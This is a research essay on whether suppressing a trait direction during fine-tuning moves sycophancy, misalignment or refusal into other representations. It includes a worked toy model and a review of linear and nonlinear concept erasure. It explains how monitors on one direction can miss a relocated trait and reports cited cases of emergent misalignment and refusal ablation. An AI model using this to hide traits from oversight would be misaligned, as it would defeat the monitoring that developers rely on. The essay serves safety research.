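# Does blocking a trait direction during training move the trait to other representations?

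## Trait directions, ways of blocking them, and what would count as relocation

Developers adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on example responses. Fine-tuning can change the model's character as well as its skills. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data showing sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) or hallucination. The models' scores for the trait in the data rose from 4–34% to 89–100%. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change behavior outside it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to write insecure code and then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this pattern emergent misalignment.

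Many traits correspond, at least approximately, to directions in the space of a model's internal activations. A developer who knows the direction for an unwanted trait can suppress that direction during training, hoping the model learns the task without the trait. The model may then never learn the trait, or gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may produce the same behaviour through other directions or some nonlinear combination of them. In the second case, a monitor on the original direction will show nothing unusual.

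### Activations and trait directions

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens and keeps one vector for each token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the arithmetic. The vector x starts as an embedding of the token. Each layer then adds two contributions to it, one from an attention component, which draws on this token and the ones before it, and one from a small feed-forward network, the MLP:

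x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors before it)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Every component adds its output to a shared running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. An activation, written h below, is the vector in the residual stream at a chosen layer and token.

Fine-tuning changes weights, not activations. Full fine-tuning updates every weight matrix W. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs less memory, keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices A and B beside it, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. If A has r rows and B has r columns, the added term can change the layer's output in at most r directions. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses r = 32 by default.

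Fine-tuning changes the weights, but *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that it can in effect add a constant vector b to the residual stream. If b lies along an existing persona direction v, so that b = αv, then fine-tuning is equivalent to steering the model along v. In that ideal case, everything the model has learned of the trait lies along one direction, and blocking that direction should work well. In real updates, however, the term BAx varies with the input, and a LoRA of rank 32 has many other directions available at every layer it modifies.

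A trait direction is a vector in activation space along which activations shift when the model shows a given trait. The usual estimate is a difference of means:

v = (mean of h over responses that show the trait) − (mean of h over responses that do not)

A persona vector is a trait direction for a character trait, computed from a model's answers to opposed prompts. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Riché and colleagues describe in detail how they used it. GPT-4.1 writes 50 questions and five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair eliciting the trait and the other suppressing it. The model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers keep a pair of answers only if both are coherent and the trait score is at least 50 under the eliciting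 prompt and below 50 under the suppressing one. They then average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each response, subtract one mean from the other, and average the result over the five prompt pairs. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies much the same procedure to 240 traits, including "speculative" and "acerbic".

What v describes depends on the layer and tokens used to compute it. Tang and colleagues steer the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at layer 20 for sycophancy and at layer 16 for hallucination. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues compare harmful with harmless instructions and read the activations just after the instruction ends, before the model writes anything. Their vector therefore reflects how the model processes a request, unlike a persona vector, which reflects how it writes an answer.

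From here on, v has length 1, and the reading on the trait direction is vᵀh, the component of an activation h along v. A reading of zero does not necessarily mean the trait is absent. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) plots readings on the refusal direction for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and shows that those for harmless prompts do not centre near zero. Setting the reading to zero in that model may not stop it from refusing, and may push its activations outside their normal range. In gemma-2b-it, the readings for harmless prompts are closer to zero. The original model's reading on the same prompts is a safer baseline than zero.

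Two other tools yield directions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. If the probe is linear, its weights form a vector that can serve as v. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are called SAE latents. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses SAEs with more than 60,000 latents each.

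All of these methods identify a direction by its correlation with a trait. Activation along a direction can differ between sycophantic and frank answers without helping to produce them. Researchers test for a causal role by adding the direction to a model that lacks the trait, to see whether the trait appears, and removing it from a model that has the trait, to see whether the trait stops. In the 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, the refusal direction passed both tests.

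### Four interventions and their effect on the gradient

Projection subtracts from an activation its component along v:

h′ = h − v(vᵀh)

Multiplying h′ by vᵀ gives vᵀh′ = 0 for any h, because vᵀv = 1. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025, which applies this operation during fine-tuning. If the unwanted concept occupies several directions, CAFT removes the subspace they span, using h′ = h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are orthonormal directions spanning that subspace. Riché and colleagues remove up to five directions at each of three layers during training and switch the projection off at deployment.

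The same operation removes the gradient that would pass through v. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h′. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to h is

(I − vvᵀ)g = g − v(vᵀg)

and its component along v is zero as well. Take a matrix W that produced the activation as h = Wz. Its gradient is (g − v(vᵀg))zᵀ, so a step of plain gradient descent leaves what W writes along v exactly as it was. (Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately and can disturb that component slightly, as a side effect.) This holds only if the projection is part of the computation that backpropagation differentiates. Suppose a programmer subtracted the same vector but treated it as a constant. The forward pass would be identical, yet the whole of g would reach W, including the part along v.

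Projecting out v at only one layer lets later layers write along v again. It also lets an earlier layer write along v, if a layer in between copies the signal into a different direction before the projection. Projecting at every layer prevents both, but it doesn't affect directions at right angles to v.

A penalty leaves the activation alone and makes a high reading costly:

total loss = task loss + λ(vᵀh)²

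The extra term contributes a gradient of 2λ(vᵀh)v, which pulls the reading back towards zero and grows with the reading. If the task loss pulls the reading upwards with a steady slope s, the two balance at vᵀh = s/(2λ). Any finite λ therefore leaves some of the signal in place. Ustaomeroglu and Qu use a more selective penalty on SAE latents. They run a frozen copy of the base model on the same text and compare the activation zₖ of each chosen latent k in the two models:

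penalty = average of [ Σ ReLU(zₖ − zₖ(base))² over k in K⁺ + Σ ReLU(zₖ(base) − zₖ)² over k in K⁻ ]

ReLU(u) equals u when u is positive and zero otherwise. K⁺ is the set of latents that rise with misalignment, and K⁻ is the set that fall with it, so the penalty is zero unless training moves a latent past its base value in the misaligned direction. The penalty is measured at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, so its gradient reaches only layers 1 to 20, and layers 21 to 32 train on the task loss alone.

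A developer can also build the projection into the weights:

W′ = W − vvᵀW

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) shows that the equivalence follows from linearity: if h = Wz and W′ = W − vvᵀW, then W′z = h − v(vᵀh). To reproduce a projection at every layer and token, the developer must edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream (the embeddings, attention outputs and MLP outputs), along with any output biases. Multiplying vvᵀW by a factor a between 0 and 1 removes only part of the component along v. Unlike a projection in the forward pass, this edit changes only the starting point of training. The gradient along v is intact, so later steps can make the weights write along v again.

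Addition shifts the activation by a fixed amount:

h′ = h + αv

During fine-tuning, preventative steering adds a vector v that points towards the unwanted trait, then removes it at deployment. Adding a constant does not alter the derivative, so the gradient passes through the addition unchanged, but the loss changes. A model pushed towards sycophancy gives sycophantic training answers a higher probability, so training pushes the weights less towards the trait. Projection, the penalty and the weight edit block the trait direction by removing, penalising or holding down the activation along it. Addition instead supplies the direction, though Tang and colleagues found that it only partly suppressed the trait at their highest coefficient.

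### Conditions for relocation

Relocation has taken place if three conditions hold after training with a block.

1. The model shows the behaviour.
2. The blocked direction does not carry it.
3. Another representation demonstrably does.

Human or automatic judges can determine whether the first condition holds by scoring responses to prompts outside the training data. The second condition requires that the reading along v stay at the base model's level on the responses that show the trait, and that removing v from the trained model leave the behaviour intact. If the block was a projection that the developer switches off at deployment, as in CAFT, these tests should use the deployed model, because without the projection its weights may produce activations along v.

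The third condition is the hardest to meet. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so a successful probe for the trait is not enough. Linear guardedness, the property that no linear predictor recovers a concept better than a constant guess, likewise concerns what can be read from the activations, not what the model uses. Intervention gives stronger evidence. Researchers can search the trained model for a new direction and then add and remove it, as they did with the original one. They can also use activation patching, in which they run two models on the same prompts, replace some of one model's activations with the other's, and observe the behaviour. If a sycophantic model stops being sycophantic when its layer-20 activations are replaced with the base model's, the signal for sycophancy was present at layer 20.

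Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, come close to producing relocation on purpose. They want models that still refuse harmful requests when any one direction is removed. In each of ten rounds, they find a direction that controls refusal, project it out together with all the earlier ones at every layer, and train the model to refuse without them. In Llama3-8B, several of these directions can produce refusal on their own. Adding any one of three of them made the model comply with fewer than 10% of harmless requests. Removing all ten at once raised the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison run that blocked only the newest direction in each round, the same removal raised the share to 97%.

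So training a model while blocking a growing set of directions can create new carriers for a behaviour. But the early directions become active again on harmful prompts once the projection is off, so refusal has been duplicated more than moved. No one knows what carries the refusal that remains after all ten directions are removed. The directions from the last five rounds show almost no activation on harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suggest that the model may by then rely on nonlinear mechanisms, which they leave for future work. The remaining refusal does not meet the third condition.

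### Four lookalikes

A trait may persist under a block because the block is too weak, without having moved to other representations. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's model gave misaligned answers to 40% of general test prompts. With their penalty at λ = 10³, it did so on 21%. Raising λ to 10⁵, with no other change, reduced misalignment to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Much of the misalignment that remained at λ = 10³ therefore probably still depended on the penalised latents. Measuring those latents in the trained model would test this directly, since activations above their base values would show that the block had not fully suppressed them.

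The trait may also appear only under some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making one in the maritime industry. It also gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, and 0% of the time to the same remark about a road trip. The experiment did not involve blocking a direction, but the same pattern would mislead a study that did. Readings from generic prompts would look normal even though the trait appeared on prompts about the sea, where the original direction might well be carrying it. Taking the readings on the prompts that bring out the trait would avoid this problem.

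Drift in the meaning of a direction is harder to exclude. Suppose that v separates sycophantic from frank answers in the base model, and that fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts changes the layers so that v tracks politeness instead. Then v would miss sycophancy even if the block had not displaced the trait. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider drift as an explanation for misalignment that returned in their longer training runs, and judge it unlikely, partly because their autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well. They acknowledge that this is a light check, because good reconstruction does not prove that each latent has kept its meaning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some reassurance by finding that vectors for four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) stay informative across checkpoints and later training stages, but it does not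 test them under a block. A control run with the same fine-tuning and no block would help. If v shifts just as far in that run, the block did not cause the shift.

Finally, the model may already have had a second route to the behaviour, and training may only have made the model rely on it more. Refusal is a plausible example. Coalson and Hong cite several studies that find refusal spread over multiple features in ordinary chat models, although removing one direction was enough to disable it in the four models they tested. Glass and colleagues cut the refusal direction out of a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model on a general instruction dataset, and much of the refusal came back. They could not tell whether fine-tuning had revived older circuits or built new ones, and they did not test whether the original direction still carried the behaviour.

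A model that had a second route to the behaviour before training can satisfy all three conditions, so researchers cannot distinguish this case from relocation by inspecting the trained model alone. They also need to add the newly found direction to the starting model. If this induces the behaviour, the route existed before training. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can look for existing routes before training and block them along with v, but has no list of the routes that training might create.

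## A small model of blocking, worked with numbers

How much of a trait survives a block depends on what other ways training has to fit the data and how quickly it can use them. The toy model below, which has three adjustable weights, illustrates this. It is not a published result, and its numbers are not estimates for any real language model.

### Three routes to one output

Suppose the training data consist of bad financial advice. Represent the change they require in the model's answers as a single output that has to rise from 0 to 1. Three routes can supply it:

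- The main trait route, of strength a = 1, is the known trait direction. It makes the model broadly willing to do harm.
- A second trait route, of strength b = 0.1, produces the same broad willingness through another representation.
- A narrow task route, of strength c = 0.3, produces bad advice about money and nothing else.

Each route has one weight (u, w and n respectively), which starts at zero. A route's strength is the amount by which the output rises when its weight grows by 1. The loss is

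L = ½(1 − au − bw − cn)²

Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. Let E = 1 − au − bw − cn be the part of the output still missing. Each weight then moves at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the loss:

du/dt = aE, dw/dt = bE, dn/dt = cE

The weights therefore stay in the ratio a : b : c throughout. A route contributes its weight times its strength, so the contributions stand in the ratio a² : b² : c². Strength counts twice because a stronger route both learns faster and gets more output from each unit of weight. If S is the sum of the squared strengths of the open routes, then dE/dt = −SE, which gives E = exp(−St). A route of strength k has contributed

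(k²/S)(1 − exp(−St))

by time t.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains a general result that leads to the same shares. In linear regression, gradient flow ends at the best-fitting solution closest to its starting point. Here that solution is (u, w, n) = (a, b, c)/S. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a vanishingly small penalty on the squared size of the weights selects the same solution. Gradient flow favours the strong route because it reaches the required output with the smallest change in weights.

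With all three routes open, S = 1.10 and the two trait routes supply 1.01/1.10, or about 92% of the output. The second trait route accounts for less than one percentage point of that, because the main route removes most of the error before w has grown. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a related effect in neural networks, where strong features leave little gradient for learning the weaker features coupled to them.

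### Blocking the main route

In the first case there is no narrow route, so only the trait can fit the data. Without a block, the trait reaches 99% of the required output by time 5. A block that holds the main route's contribution at zero also removes that route's gradient, which reduces S from 1.01 to 0.01. The trait then reaches 5% at time 5, 63% at time 100 and 95% at time 300. The block slows the trait about a hundredfold but doesn't change where training ends. The reading on the main route stays at zero throughout the blocked training.

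Someone who stopped at time 5 would conclude that the block had worked. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs, in which misalignment returned, are consistent with this pattern. Lifting the block at time 300 would not reveal the trait on the main route, because only 5% of the error remains to train it.

Adding a penalty of λ(au)² to the loss, with λ = 10, gives a slightly different time course. The reading on the main route quickly rises to about 5%, where the penalty balances the pull of the data. That pull weakens as the second route reduces the error, so the reading falls to about 2% at time 100 and 0.3% at time 300, while the second route climbs to 61% and 94%. The trait first leaks through the weak block and then relocates to the second route, so a falling reading on the penalised direction is not evidence that the trait is fading.

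With the narrow route open and the main route blocked, S = 0.10, and the trait ends at 0.01/0.10 = 10% instead of 92%. The narrow route supplies the other 90%. Blocking works well here because the narrow route can fit the data without involving the trait and is three times as strong as the remaining trait route.

Blocking multiplies the contributions of both remaining routes by 11 and leaves their ratio at 1 to 9. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a similar result for linear classifiers that can use several shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in training but may fail later. When the features separate the training data perfectly, a feature's influence is proportional to its squared size. Training on edited examples that make one shortcut uninformative multiplies the weights on the others by the same factor. In such a model, the relative strengths of the remaining routes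 before training determine how they divide the output under a block.

Suppose the narrow route can supply at most 0.8, perhaps because some of the bad advice in the data has nothing to do with money. It reaches that limit at time 22, when the trait is at about 9%. After that, only the second trait route can reduce the error, at its own slow rate. The trait reaches 16% at time 122 and approaches 20%. The loss has already fallen by almost 99% at time 22, so more than half of the final trait comes from removing the last 1% of the loss. Without the block, the narrow route would supply only 8% and never reach its limit.

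| Open routes | Final share of the trait | Time to reach 95% of the required output |
|---|---|---|
| Main and second | 100% | 3 |
| Second only | 100% | 300 |
| Main, second and narrow | 92% | 3 |
| Second and narrow | 10% | 30 |
| Second and narrow, with narrow limited to 0.8 | 20% | 102 |

These results assume that the trait has only one weak alternative route. Because squared strengths add, a hundred separate trait routes of strength 0.1 would together match the main route. Blocking the main route would then leave the trait at 92%, even with an unlimited narrow route available.

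An experiment on a real model suggests that the alternative routes can be strong. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch (one pass through the data) on responses written to be evil. One run removed the gradient's component along the "evil" persona vector at every layer and token. The model scored 89.6 out of 100 for the trait, against 90.0 with the gradient intact. If the vector had been a dominant route with one weak alternative, the model should have learned the trait much more slowly. But the forward pass was not blocked, so changes in earlier layers could have raised activation along the vector indirectly. The experiment shows that a model can learn the trait without a direct gradient along its vector, but not which representation carried it.

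### Supplying the main route from outside

In every case so far, the data still require an output of 1, and a block only restricts how the model can produce it. The alternative is to remove the demand for the trait. During training, add a fixed amount s through the main route and take it away afterwards:

L = ½(1 − s − au − bw − cn)²

With all three routes open, the weights now learn to supply 1 − s, and the two trait routes again account for 92% of that amount.

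- If s = 1, the error is zero from the start and no route receives any gradient.
- If s = 0.6, the model learns the missing 0.4, and the trait stands at 37% once the supply is gone.
- If s = 1.5, the output has to come down by 0.5. The trait ends at −46%, meaning that the model has learned the opposite of the trait.

The exact amount protects against the second trait route even if nobody knows that route exists, because all the routes learn from the same error. For the same reason, the narrow route learns nothing, which is a drawback if the developer wanted the model to learn what that route carries.

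Grant and colleagues derive the corresponding relation for preventative steering. For a persona vector v added at every token with strength α, the chain rule gives

dL/dα = sum over tokens of (gradient of L with respect to h)ᵀv

The loss is therefore lowest where the total gradient along v changes sign. Below that strength, training pushes activations further towards the trait, and above it training pushes them back. On the evil data, before any fine-tuning, the measured loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, and the average alignment between the gradient and the vector changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. At this balance point, a real model still has gradients along other directions, unlike the toy model at s = 1.

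The idea of supplying an unwanted solution during training predates persona vectors. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) applies it to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task in which superficial cues often give away the answer. It trains one classifier on those cues, trains a second to learn only what the first gets wrong, and uses the second alone at test time. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) similarly combines the predictions of a biased model and a main model in the training loss, then drops the biased model.

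Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (*Anatomy of Post-Training*, 2026) call this "explaining away" a concept. They treat the reward in preference training as a sum of terms for different concepts, and look for ways to cancel the term for an unwanted one. A developer can steer the model towards the concept during training, ask for it in the prompt, subtract a score for it from the reward, or filter out the examples that favour it. The paper contrasts its use of steering with CAFT. In the toy model's terms, CAFT closes a route and leaves the demand at 1.

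### What the model omits

The toy model is linear in its weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) shows when a linear model is a reasonable description of fine-tuning. The paper penalises the distance between the fine-tuned and original weights and bounds the gap between the real model and its linear approximation. It also cites earlier evidence that ordinary fine-tuning does not always stay close to linear. When it doesn't, the strengths change during training. The toy model cannot represent that change, so it can show training using a trait route that was available from the start, but not creating a new one.

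The model also treats the routes as perfect substitutes. Alavi analyses a second case, in which each feature predicts the label imperfectly and the features' errors are independent. Each feature's weight then depends on its own reliability, and neutralising one shortcut leaves the other weights unchanged. A block causes compensation only to the extent that the remaining routes can substitute for the blocked one.

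Adding layers sharpens the competition between routes. In this version, each route has two weights in sequence, so the second trait route contributes b·w₁·w₂, and every weight starts at 0.01. With the main route blocked and the narrow one open without a limit, the trait ends at about 0.03% instead of 10%, because the stronger route's early lead compounds. Without the narrow route, the trait stays below 5% until time 43 and passes 95% by time 72. A long period with little sign of the trait would therefore be even more misleading here than in the single-layer model.

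The published model closest to the toy model is a linear network with two parallel pathways, studied in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023). When each pathway had four layers and one was blocked for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature, and the blocked pathway did not recover them later. A block from epoch 750 to 900 had almost no effect because both pathways had already learned the features. In another run, Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway for 200 epochs and permanently disabled one feature in the other. After the block ended, the first pathway learned only the disabled feature, much as the second trait route in the toy model supplies what a limited narrow route cannot. Early blocks shifted more of the learning to the other pathway in deeper networks.

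Large training steps can weaken this winner-takes-all tendency. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, find that small steps concentrate a feature in one of several deep pathways. With large enough steps, that solution becomes unstable, and training spreads the feature across pathways again. The 0.03% above therefore depends on the very small steps of gradient flow as well as on depth.

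Each route in the toy model has its own weights, whereas the layers of a language model serve many behaviours at once. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) finds that pathways learn faster when they share layers. If the narrow route and the second trait route shared a layer, learning the task could also strengthen the trait, and the squared-strength rule would then understate the trait's share.

The results also depend on the optimiser. Language models are usually trained with Adam, whose first step uses only the gradient's sign (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *The Rich and the Simple*). If every step did this, all the weights in the toy model would grow at the same speed, and each route's share would be proportional to its strength instead of its square. With the main route blocked and the narrow route unlimited, the trait would end at 0.1/0.4 = 25%, compared with 10% under gradient flow.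 Without the narrow route, the block would delay the trait 11-fold instead of 101-fold. In a related result from the same paper, small nonlinear networks trained with gradient descent relied on one of two informative input dimensions, while those trained with Adam used both.

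## What linear concept erasure removes and what it leaves

The toy model includes a second trait route by assumption. Whether a real model has one depends partly on whether its activations still differ between, for example, sycophantic and frank answers after a developer removes the trait direction. Research on concept erasure, the removal of a property such as gender from a model's representations, provides an exact answer for linear differences and many measurements of nonlinear ones.

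### Guardedness and equal means

Let x be an activation and z a label for the concept, such as 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 for a frank one. A linear predictor computes b + Wx, while a constant predictor outputs the same b for every x. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) say that the activations linearly guard z if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the prediction, including squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

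Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor of the class beats the best constant prediction. It holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because the loss is convex. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss within each class is at least its loss at the class mean. If every class mean equals μ, the predictor therefore does no better than the constant prediction b + Wμ. Conversely, suppose a constant prediction is optimal under cross-entropy. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is then zero at W = 0. With two classes, this gradient is proportional to the difference between the class means, so the means must be equal.

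Persona vectors are differences of class means, so the theorem applies almost directly. If δ is the mean of x over sycophantic answers minus the mean over frank ones, a map that sends x to Px + b equalises the two means exactly when Pδ = 0. Projecting out v = δ/|δ| satisfies this condition. Apart from details of how the averages are weighted, projecting out a persona vector therefore removes everything a linear predictor could learn about the trait from the activations used to compute the vector. Those activations are averages over whole responses at one layer of the starting model, and the guarantee does not extend to single tokens, other prompts or the model after training.

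### The smallest sufficient change

Many maps satisfy Pδ = 0, and some of them destroy a lot of unrelated information. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared distance between x and its edited version. It first subtracts the overall mean μ and whitens the data, which means rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. It then projects out the direction that separates the class means in the whitened space, and finally reverses the whitening. For two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the steps reduce to

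r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Like the ordinary projection, this moves x only along δ, but by a different amount. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, each with variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 and an overall mean of zero, and the class means differ only in the first coordinate. The ordinary projection sets the first coordinate to zero, a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second coordinate, which is the best linear prediction of the first from the second. The mean squared change is only 0.36, and the result is just as well guarded because the class means are equal in the second coordinate.

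After LEACE, the reading on the trait direction varies with the second coordinate, but its average no longer differs between the classes. Setting the reading to zero, as CAFT does, therefore removes more than linear guardedness requires.

Removing a probe's direction can leave some of the concept detectable by a linear probe. In the same example, the weights of the best least-squares probe point along (1, −0.8), because the probe uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. Projecting out that direction leaves a difference between the class means 62% as long as the original, and a new probe would find it. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, addresses this by repeatedly training a new probe and projecting out its direction. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part-of-speech information, in 18 categories, from the language model BERT. After 20 rounds it had removed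 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

### A difference that the means do not show

Two classes can have equal means and still look different. Suppose that one coordinate x of the activations is normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes, but with standard deviation 1 for frank answers and 3 for sycophantic ones. Both kinds of answer are equally common. Logistic regression with enough data would give x a weight of zero, since no linear predictor beats a constant under its loss. But extreme values are more common among sycophantic answers. The two densities cross where

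exp(−x²/2) = (1/3) exp(−x²/18)

which gives x² = (9/4) ln 3, or |x| ≈ 1.57. The rule "sycophantic if |x| > 1.57" is right about 88% of frank answers and 60% of sycophantic ones, or about 74% overall.

The persona vector has no component along this coordinate, so projecting the vector out leaves x unchanged. An MLP layer can compute |x| with just two hidden units, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The average of |x| is 0.80 for frank answers and 2.39 for sycophantic ones. If the MLP writes |x| into the residual stream, the class means differ again one layer later, along the direction the MLP writes to. A projection at that layer would remove the new difference only if it lay along the directions the developer had chosen in advance.

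Belrose and colleagues erase a concept at every layer with a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit and apply an eraser at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the second layer, fit the next eraser there, and continue to the last layer. Each eraser therefore removes the mean differences that the model produces after the earlier edits. Fine-tuning keeps changing the weights, so erasers fitted at the start would gradually go out of date.

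Even after erasure, a linear rule can be more accurate than a constant guess. In the example, the one-sided rule "sycophantic if x > 1.57" is right 62% of the time, against 50% for a constant guess. The theorem allows this because it is about convex losses, and accuracy is not one. A probe trained with a convex loss will not find this rule.

### Classifiers that use the erased representation

People usually train another model on the erased representation, for example to predict sentiment after gender has been removed. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) ask whether that second model's predictions can reveal the erased concept. They call a representation log-linearly guarded if neither logistic regression nor its multiclass version, softmax regression, can use it to reduce cross-entropy in predicting the concept by a small amount ε or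 more, compared with ignoring the representation.

When a second model has two possible answers, those answers provably leak less than ε as well. The proof covers a simplified family of models whose output probability is either p or 1 − p. In this family, a classifier that reads another classifier's yes-or-no answer is equivalent to a single classifier applied directly to the representation, so if no direct classifier can recover the concept, the two-step version cannot either.

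A second result uses accuracy instead of cross-entropy. Suppose the concept's two classes are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance at predicting the concept by ε or more. Then for any binary linear classifier, the difference in how often the two classes receive each answer, summed over both answers, is at most 4ε. The choice of measure matters for the unequal-variance feature, which is perfectly guarded under convex losses even though its best linear rule beats chance by 12 percentage points. That rule answers "yes" for 30% of one class and 6% of the other. The difference is 24 points for each answer, or 48 in total, which is the most the bound allows.

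The protection can fail completely when a classifier has more than two answers. In one example, four tight clusters of equal size sit at the corners of a square. The concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both class means are at the origin. A softmax classifier with four answers can identify each point's cluster, and therefore whether the concept is present, by giving each answer a weight vector that points at one corner. Each comparison between two answers is linear, but together the comparisons divide the plane into four regions, and no single line could separate the two with the concept from the two without it.

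This matters for language models because their last layer is a softmax over the whole vocabulary. Earlier work argued that such a layer could not recover an erased concept because it is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues show that this argument fails, so projecting out a trait direction just before the output does not by itself stop the trait from influencing word choice.

The experiments used BERT's representations of short online biographies, from which an adversarial linear method had erased gender. Classifiers trained to tell apart 15 pairs of professions leaked far less about gender in their predictions than classifiers trained specifically to leak it. When a classifier trained to leak gender had 4 to 8 possible answers, its answers recovered almost all the gender information. This result shows what a classifier can do when its training rewards the leak, which ordinary fine-tuning does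 only if the concept helps to fit the data.

### What nonlinear probes recover

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four vision models' embeddings of celebrity photographs, then measured how well probes could still detect those attributes. They used AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example with the attribute higher than a random one without it, so chance is 0.5. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55, because the class means in a sample only approximate those in the population. Small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

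LEACE removed nearly all of the linear signal but left a strong nonlinear one. These results come from image embeddings, so we shouldn't expect the same figures for sycophancy in a language model. But they show that a concept can remain in a neural representation even when its class means are equal.

Several methods try to remove the nonlinear part as well. One extension of linear erasure maps the activations into a larger space of nonlinear features and applies linear erasure there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, note that this protects only against predictors that are linear in that space. In their tests on text representations, nonlinear probes could still predict gender or race after erasure with the best earlier methods. Their accuracy was 8 to 12 percentage points above chance when the language model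 was frozen and 12 to 14 points above chance on fine-tuned representations.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) match the whole distribution of activations across classes instead of only the mean. They search for a projection that minimizes a distance between the two classes' distributions, which is zero only when the distributions coincide. The method works best when LEACE first removes the strong linear signal, but it still has to discard many dimensions. On BERT's 768-dimensional biography representations, it brought gender probes close to chance while keeping 150 dimensions, and closer still while keeping 50.

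Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains an encoder to rewrite the activations so that they depend less on the concept. In each round, it measures this dependence by how strongly any function of the rewritten activations can covary with any function of the concept. If no such pair of functions covaries, the activations and the concept are statistically independent. The encoder also learns to keep the activations informative about the original input and, where labels are available, about the task. A second step then rearranges the activations to make the useful information easier to preserve in the next round.

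Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder whose encoder produces a code that should be independent of the concept. The decoder must rebuild the original activation from that code and the concept label, so the code can leave out the label but must keep everything else. They prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence are together enough for complete nonlinear erasure, assuming the rest of the information is independent of the concept. Finite training may not achieve perfect reconstruction and independence, so their evidence for a real model still comes from probes.

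The biographies are a common test of how much other information erasure removes. The goal is to reduce the accuracy of gender prediction to chance, about 54% to 56% in these tests, while preserving the ability to predict a person's profession.

| Treatment of BERT's representations | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (Saillenfest and Lemberger) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
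| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator without profession labels (Simai and colleagues' test) | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels (same test) | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder (Simai and colleagues) | about 56% | about 74% |

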